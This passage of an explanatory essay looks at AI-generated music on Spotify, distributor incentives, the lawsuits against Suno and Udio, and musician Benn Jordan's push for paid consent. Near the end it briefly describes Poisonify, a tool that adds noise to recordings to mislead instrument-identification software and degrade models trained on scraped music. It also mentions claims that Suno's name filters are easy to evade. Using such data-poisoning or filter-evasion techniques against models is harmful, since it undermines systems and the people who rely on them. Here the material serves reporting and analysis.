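Both kinds of mistake fit distributors' financial incentives. Spotify charges distributors for artificial streams but not for AI music. Someone who uploads AI-generated songs pays the same subscription as anyone else, and a distributor that turns them away loses a customer and has to pay for a detector. Distributors therefore have a reason to be harsh about suspicious plays but little reason to ask how the music was made. CD Baby and Horus have since changed their policies to allow AI music.

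Pricing could change this without a detector. A year of Suno and a cheap distribution plan cost about $126 for up to 6,000 songs, or two cents each. At CD Baby's $9.99 a track, distributing that many songs would cost nearly $60,000. But many human musicians would also pay more, about $120 for twelve songs a year instead of $25 or less. A fee that rises with volume would be fairer, because human musicians in the study released about one track a month on average. Fewer than 3% of the AI acts released at least 30 a month, and together they produced more tracks than all the other AI acts combined. Identity checks might help too, because people who mass-produce AI music say on Reddit that they avoid distributors that ask for identification.

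### What Spotify does about AI music

Under pro-rata payment, Spotify has no direct financial reason to stop AI-generated tracks, because it pays out the same total whether the plays go to The Flashbulb or to an AI-generated piano album. Wu and colleagues estimate that AI music earned about 0.3% of Spotify's royalties from January to May 2026, or $13.4 million, nearly all of which would otherwise have gone to other rightsholders.

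The indirect reasons for stopping it are better. Subscribers may leave if their recommendations fill up with music they feel tricked into hearing, and Spotify needs the goodwill of the labels that license the music people came for. Spotify says it labels AI artists mainly to maintain listeners' trust, and it cites protecting the royalty pool as a reason for fighting spam.

Spotify has done a fair amount against spam. In September 2025 it reported removing over 75 million "spammy" tracks in twelve months, equal to more than a third of its present catalogue. Wu and colleagues call these AI tracks, but Spotify's description of spam also covers duplicates, very short tracks and titles designed to manipulate its search results. Spotify also announced a filter that would identify uploaders who use such tactics and stop recommending their tracks, which it promised to introduce cautiously to avoid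 punishing the wrong people. Stereogum's *Spotify Rolls Out AI Persona Badges, Removes 75 Million “Spammy Tracks”* reported the same total in October 2026, so it is hard to tell how much Spotify has removed since.

Since April 2026, Spotify has also let musicians declare which parts of a song they made with AI, but it warns that a song without a declaration may still contain AI. A "Verified by Spotify" badge confirms that an artist is a real person. Another feature lets musicians approve releases before they appear on their profiles, which ought to prevent the sort of hijacking Ormella suffered. It evidently doesn't protect everyone, since Maiberg put an AI song on a real band's page in September 2026.

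The biggest change came on 11 August 2026, when Spotify announced its "AI Persona" badge for artists who don't exist. Stereogum's *Spotify Announces Badge For "AI Personas," Will Exclude Their Music From Recommendations* (2026) reported that Spotify will by default keep these artists' music out of editorial playlists and personalised recommendations unless a listener follows them. Artists can declare themselves AI personas, and Spotify's staff also look for profiles with photorealistic AI-generated identities, starting with those that have larger audiences.

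The badge should work reasonably well on an act like Slime Dot, the AI singer with a face and a backstory. It will probably miss much of the music that competes with human background musicians, because it depends on the artist's public identity rather than how the songs were made. Someone who releases generated sleep music under a plain name and a picture of a cloud isn't presenting the artist as a photorealistic person. Deezer's system would tag those tracks because it analyses the audio.

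The badge doesn't stop payment either. Spotify says that "all music is treated equally, regardless of the tools used to make it", and that royalties depend on what people play. It has moved towards the disclosure Jordan wanted, but not towards withholding money from those who don't disclose.

Spotify notifies artists when its staff apply the badge and lets them appeal, but a human musician accused of using bots still has to go through a distributor.

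### Cheap music on playlists

Some critics suspect that Spotify secretly likes AI music because it is cheap. The best evidence for this kind of motive comes from the journalist Liz Pelly, who wrote *Mood Machine*, her book about the company. Pelly told KQED in 2025 that Spotify had introduced a programme called Perfect Fit Content by 2017. Production companies supplied stock music for playlists such as lo-fi beats and ambient piano, under invented artist names and biographies. They accepted lower royalties, and Spotify gave their tracks priority. Pelly found that by 2023 these tracks made up over 90% of the music on hundreds of playlists.

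Suppose stock music gets 10% of the imaginary service's 250 million plays for the month. At the normal rate of $0.004 per play, those plays cost the service $100,000. If the suppliers accept half that rate (an invented figure), the plays cost $50,000 and the service can keep the other $50,000. Pelly has also described artists taking a 30% lower rate in return for promotion, according to Deeper Listen's *Spotify and The Costs of the Perfect Playlist*. A musician who accepted that rate on every stream would need about 43% more plays to earn the same amount.

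Pelly's reporting is good evidence that Spotify has put cheaper stock music in front of listeners and let them believe in artists who didn't exist, but it isn't evidence that Spotify favours AI-generated tracks. Real musicians made the stock music, usually for an upfront fee, and Spotify saved money through a special contract. An AI song that arrives through DistroKid on ordinary terms costs Spotify as much per play as any other song.

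The recommendation data, which mostly predates the August 2026 policy, also suggests that Spotify wasn't favouring AI-generated music. Wu and colleagues found that AI-generated tracks made up 5.1% of Spotify's catalogue but only 1.2% of the 33 million tracks in its main recommendation network. This may be because few people play them, so it doesn't prove that Spotify was holding them back, but it would be surprising if Spotify were promoting them.

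The suspicion would be much more serious if the stock-music companies replaced their musicians with an AI generator and kept their playlist deals. Spotify would then have a financial reason to prefer AI music, and the new badge might not reveal the music's origin, because the profile of an invented pianist doesn't need a photograph.

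## Whether AI companies take value from musicians

Jordan's complaint about training would stand even if Spotify removed every AI-generated track tomorrow. It has three steps:

1. Suno and Udio built their generators from musicians' recordings, without asking or paying.
2. The generated songs compete with the musicians whose work went into them.
3. Subscribers pay the generator's owner, and those musicians get nothing.

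Jordan's complaint is mostly that AI companies don't pay musicians for training on their work, and only partly that AI music takes their listeners. In a November 2025 radio interview, Marketplace's *How one musician fights back against AI training*, he said AI music wasn't much competition in quality, but that artists should still get paid for training. "Somehow with the AI industry, they've gotten away with it," he said.

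Suno could probably afford to pay something. It had passed two million paid subscribers by February 2026, according to Planet Money's *The grueling fight over who profits from AI music*. In June it raised over $400 million from investors who valued the company at $5.4 billion, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Judge clears UMG and Sony to accuse Suno of pirating YouTube*. That valuation reflects the recordings, but also a lot of engineering and hopes of future profits, so it doesn't measure what Suno took from musicians.

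### The Flashbulb imitations

Jordan's own evidence is that Suno and Udio produced recognisable imitations of The Flashbulb on request. The Flashbulb's recordings are the obvious source of that sound, but a model trained only on similar electronic artists might also get fairly close. Jordan also knew what he had asked for, which makes a resemblance easier to hear.

A fairer test would compare songs generated from the name with songs generated from a description of the music that left the name out. Fans who didn't know which was which would pick the ones that sounded like The Flashbulb. If they picked songs from both sets at the same rate, the name would have added little.

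The singer-songwriter Jason Isbell and three other artists rely on similar tests in a proposed class action they filed against Suno in September 2026. According to FindLaw's description of the complaint, typing "Ed Calle" produced Latin jazz with saxophone flourishes. Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026) reports that Suno says it blocks requests for songs in the likeness of a known artist. In their complaint, the plaintiffs call these filters inconsistent and easy to evade.

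An amended complaint repeats the test on v6, a set of models that Suno launched on 9 September and says it trained on licensed music. Typing "Carl Craig", the name of a Detroit techno producer, produced Detroit techno, according to 송 (2026), in *수노 v6 “라이선스 음악만 학습” 내세웠지만…이름 넣자 스타일 모방곡 나왔다는 주장*. Suno denies copying his style. If its account of the training is true, and Craig's recordings weren't among the licensed ones, then a generator can produce a plausible style from a musician's name without having trained on that musician's recordings. That would weaken Jordan's test as evidence of training.

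Copyright doesn't protect a style. In Isbell's complaint, the plaintiffs say they claim no ownership of "any genre, style, or musical idea", Music Business Worldwide reports. They rely instead on the right of publicity, which gives people control over commercial use of their name and identity.

Output that reproduces an actual song is much better evidence of copying. SOCAN, which collects royalties for Canadian songwriters, lists 150 public Suno songs in its own lawsuit. SOCAN's *Innovation Must Respect Human Creativity* says its examples contain all or a substantial part of existing works, including Avril Lavigne's "Sk8er Boi". The users who made them may have typed in the lyrics or uploaded audio, which would explain some of the resemblance. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, the major labels supplied Chuck Berry's lyrics in one of their own tests, so only the music in that test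 could be evidence of copying.

Suno has since admitted most of what these tests were meant to prove. In court filings quoted by Planet Money, Suno acknowledged training on "essentially all music files of reasonable quality" on the open internet. Jordan's albums have been online for years, so Suno's earlier models almost certainly learned from them. In October 2026, Suno again admitted using a downloading tool to take training audio from YouTube, according to PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit* (2026).

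### The generators' defence

Suno and Udio say their training was fair use, a US doctrine that permits some uses of copyrighted work without permission and that courts apply case by case. Suno argues that it showed a program millions of recordings to derive statistical insights, that any copying happened out of public view, and that the result was a new product. Nobody listens to the training copies, and a new song in an old style isn't a copy. Human musicians also learn from records without a training licence, but no musician can write songs for two million subscribers.

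Jordan's low opinion of AI music helps Suno's fair use defence, because courts consider whether a use harms the market for the original. The labels can answer that unpaid training costs them licence fees, and that Suno's recent deals show that training licences have a price. That argument is somewhat circular, since Suno owes a fee only if the use wasn't fair.

Defenders of AI music generators also argue that the tools let more people make music. Mikey Shulman, Suno's co-founder and chief executive, said in a clip that circulated in January 2025 that "it's not really enjoyable to make music now". He argued that it takes time and practice, and that most people don't enjoy most of the time they spend on it.

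Shulman's phrasing annoyed many musicians, but the argument behind it is reasonable. Plenty of people would like to make a song for a friend's birthday and will never spend five years learning the guitar. If they wouldn't have hired a musician either, musicians lose nothing when they make the song with AI.

*The Fight to Protect Music in the Age of AI* (2025), a Freemedia blog post about the Poisonify video, says Jordan found Shulman's statement delusional and quotes him as saying, "I still enjoy making music all the time." This isn't a very good reply, because someone who has made records since the 1990s is hardly typical of the people Shulman had in mind. Jordan's argument about payment is better. Suno may well give its customers something they enjoy, but it should still pay for the music it uses.

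### Where the lawsuits stand

The three major labels sued both generators in June 2024. The labels have since taken different approaches, and other music companies have signed licences without suing.

| Company | Suno | Udio |
|---|---|---|
| Universal | Suing | Settled in October 2025, with a licence |
| Sony | Suing | Suing |
| Warner | Settled in November 2025, with a licence | Settled in November 2025, with a licence |
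| Believe, which owns TuneCore | Licensed in September 2026 | Licensed by April 2026 |

Udio also has agreements with Merlin, which negotiates for independent labels, and with the publisher Kobalt, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Judge denies Sony Music bid to add over 30,000 recordings*. Sony then sued Udio a second time, Moon (2026) reported in July in *Sony files another lawsuit against AI music generator Udio*.

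The court hasn't yet decided whether Suno's training was fair use. A schedule from March 2026 gave the two sides until 8 January 2027 to ask for a ruling without a trial, according to the legal blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026). Universal and Sony have filed a second suit over 60,202 more recordings. PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026) reports that Suno asked on 30 October to pause that suit until the court rules on fair use.

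US law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each work a company wilfully infringes. For 60,202 recordings, the maximum would be about $9 billion, well above Suno's valuation. A court would probably award far less, but the risk gives Suno a good reason to buy licences even if it expects to win.

Suno could also lose over how it got the music, even if the court accepts its training as fair use. In an earlier lawsuit by authors against the AI company Anthropic, the judge ruled that training was fair use but keeping pirated copies was not. According to Complete Music Update (2026), that ruling led Universal and Sony to add a claim that Suno bypassed YouTube's protection against downloading. The judge in the Suno case has let the claim proceed.

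The German songwriters' society GEMA won a copyright case against Suno in Munich on 31 July 2026 (Music Business Worldwide, *Suno v6 AI music models launch*, 2026). Universal and Sony are still in dispute with Suno over its new v6 models, which they argue it trained indirectly on unlicensed music (Campbell, *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright*, 2026). In November, owners of rights to Elvis Presley's and Eminem's music also sued Suno (Chen, *Suno AI music generator sued again for copyright infringement*, 2026).

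### Who gets the licence money

Robert Kyncl, Warner's chief executive, expects the Suno deal to start a growing new income stream for artists and songwriters, according to Axios' *Warner Music CEO says "creation-based" revenue for artists and songwriters* (2026). Suno says it shares revenue with rightsholders but won't disclose the terms. ArtistDirect's *Suno Launches v6 AI Music Models with Licensed Catalogs* (2026) reports that the labels decide how to divide their share among artists.

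Musicians on the labels' recordings are already disputing that division. In June 2026 the American Federation of Musicians, a union, sued Universal and Warner, alleging that they had licensed its members' recordings for AI use without paying or crediting the players. The labels replied that their existing agreement with the union doesn't cover AI compensation. If they are right, a label could license a recording to Suno without owing anything to the session violinist who played on it.

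Independent musicians now have a way to get paid too, through TuneCore, the distributor that removed Jordan's albums in 2024. TuneCore and its owner, Believe, began blocking songs from unlicensed generators, including Suno, in April 2026. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno inks global licensing deal with Believe* reports that they signed with Suno four months later and agreed to distribute songs made with its new models. Artists who consent "will be compensated for their music", according to a statement in Music Week's *Suno rolls out new generation of AI music models*. A musician who owns their recordings, as Jordan does, wouldn't have to share this money with an outside label. But they have no say over the price, and the statement doesn't specify it.

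The music company BMG got Suno to settle over its past use of BMG's catalogue for training, according to Music Business Worldwide's *5 things to know about Suno’s BMG licensing deal*. Musicians without a company of that size behind them have to hope for a class action. Krystle Delgado, who interviewed Jordan as Miss Krystle in April 2024, is co-leading class actions against Suno and Udio. The one against Suno, *Justice v. Suno*, partly survived a motion to dismiss, the law firm Loeb & Loeb (2026) reports.

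### Paid consent and Voice-Swap

Jordan proposes that AI companies ask musicians for permission first and then pay them. Consent was already the theme of his December 2024 announcement on AI rights. Its description on TheTVDB calls the announcement "probably the most important message" Jordan had for artists that year.

His working example is Voice-Swap, a service that changes a recorded vocal into the voice of another, consenting singer. *Voice-Swap announces prestigious new team* (McGlynn, 2023) reports that singers receive half of the subscription revenue. The company told Radio X (2024) that it pays singers for the conversion rather than for streams, because many converted vocals never reach a streaming service. In a presentation to the World Intellectual Property Organization, Voice-Swap (2025) described the payment as a pro-rata share each time someone uses a voice. Session singers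 get a one-off buyout instead.

If 1,000 subscribers paid $10 a month, the singers would share $5,000, and one whose voice accounted for 4% of the use would get $200. This is much like Spotify's royalty pool, and adding more voices could likewise dilute each singer's payment. But Voice-Swap chooses its singers, so nobody can upload thousands of voices at once.

Voice-Swap's presentation gives no payout figures. Freemedia reports that the singers earn more from their AI voices than from Spotify, which could still be very little money. It also reports that Voice-Swap has offered artists equity and has 150,000 users. The AI Musicpreneur, a marketing newsletter, puts the number at 260,000. Neither figure shows how many people pay, since new users get some free credit.

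Jordan has a financial interest in this model. He became Voice-Swap's Creative Director in 2023 and made a video featuring the service "as part of joining the squad", according to *Watch Benn Jordan's new video on AI and Voice-Swap* (McGlynn, 2023). Voice-Swap still listed him in that role in June 2026. Freemedia calls him a co-founder and says the business was becoming Topset Labs in July 2025. But Voice-Swap was still using its old name in February 2026, when Nickels published an interview with one of its executives, *Building AI for Music Without Breaking Trust* (2026). Jordan's claims about Voice-Swap's success therefore deserve the same caution as Suno's claims about its own success.

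A generator like Suno could not easily pay musicians this way. Voice-Swap knows whose voice a customer picked, but a song from Suno draws on patterns from millions of recordings, and there is no obvious way to tell which recordings mattered. The simplest alternative is to pay the same amount for every recording.

With two million subscribers at roughly $100 a year each, Suno would take in $200 million a year. If it paid out half, as Voice-Swap does, and had trained on 20 million recordings, each recording would earn $5 a year. Jordan's 23 albums, at an assumed 15 tracks each, would earn about $1,700, or 7% of the $24,000 they averaged in annual sales. Dilution at the rates Deezer's figures suggest would cost the same catalogue a couple of hundred dollars at most. The payout is a guess, and Isbell's complaint alleges "tens of millions" of recordings, which could mean a smaller payment for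 each. Still, Jordan could easily be losing more from the missing licence fee than from all the AI-generated tracks on Spotify.

Poisonify is best understood as a way to bargain for such a fee. It adds noise that misleads the software that identifies instruments, so a cymbal might register as a harmonica. A company that scraped enough treated music could end up with a worse model, and licensing clean files would then be cheaper than scraping treated ones and repairing them. For now, most of the burden falls on the musician, because treating an album of about ten songs took two weeks on powerful graphics processors and $40 to $150 of electricity. At that speed, Jordan's 23 albums would take almost a year, and the treatment can't remove anything from models that have already learned from the untreated versions. It would be more practical if distributors did the processing, and Freemedia reports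 that the head of one, Symphonic, was open to the idea.

Jordan also tried withholding music. He said in the April 2025 video that he had "entirely stopped releasing" it, but *Papillon*, the first Flashbulb album since 2022, came out that year. When Freemedia described the video, Jordan was already finishing an album and planned to treat its tracks with a secret mixture of methods. He seems to have paused releases until he had some protection, which is still a cost for someone who lives partly from selling records.

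### Consent from a former file-sharer

Jordan's demand for licences is consistent with his decision to put his own album on piracy sites in 2008, because he was giving his own work to listeners. TorrentFreak, a site that covers file sharing, headlined its report "Pirated by iTunes, Artist Turns to BitTorrent", so he apparently already distinguished between fans who copy music and companies that sell it.

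His 2010 criticism of copyright is harder to reconcile with the present demand, because he was especially angry about copyright's effect on literature and education. A rule that every AI developer must buy training licences would be easy for Suno to follow and very hard for a university lab or a hobbyist. He could avoid the contradiction by asking only companies with commercial generators to pay, but musicians would still need copyright law, or something like it, to make those companies negotiate. Poisonify probably appeals to Jordan partly because it gives musicians some power to refuse without going to court.

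### Whether AI will replace musicians

In 2025 Jordan said that AI wouldn't replace musicians and was better suited to tools such as sampled instruments, which let a producer play recordings of a real violin or drum kit from a keyboard. He told Marketplace that people look up a musician because they are "looking for that human element".

Listeners can't reliably hear that element. In Deezer's 2025 blind test, which BGR's *AI-Generated Music Is Everywhere* was still citing in August 2026, 97% of participants failed. If passing meant judging all three songs correctly, people tossing a coin for each song would have passed 12.5% of the time. A 3% pass rate suggests that most participants weren't guessing at random and mistook at least one AI song for a human one. The result depends heavily on which three songs the testers chose, but the generators have presumably improved since then.

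Some AI acts have also found large audiences with no human performer for listeners to look up. "Through My Soul", credited to an invented singer called Enlly Blue, had passed 11 million views on YouTube by June 2026, according to ArtistDirect's *Human Musicians Reclaim AI-Generated Hit "Through My Soul"* (2026). The composer Adrian Younge called the song "constructed rather than performed" and recorded a version with a live band. On Spotify, the best-known song by The Velvet Sundown, an AI-generated band, had nearly five million streams. BGR values those streams at about $15,000 or more, which is less than Jordan's catalogue averaged in a year.

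Jordan's forecast still looks fairly likely to hold for musicians whose fans follow them as people, but much less so for work where nobody asks who the musician was. Jordan has written music for television and advertising, and viewers of a commercial seldom learn the composer's name. A client who is happy with a generated piece can save the whole fee, and the composer's lost income won't appear in any streaming figures.
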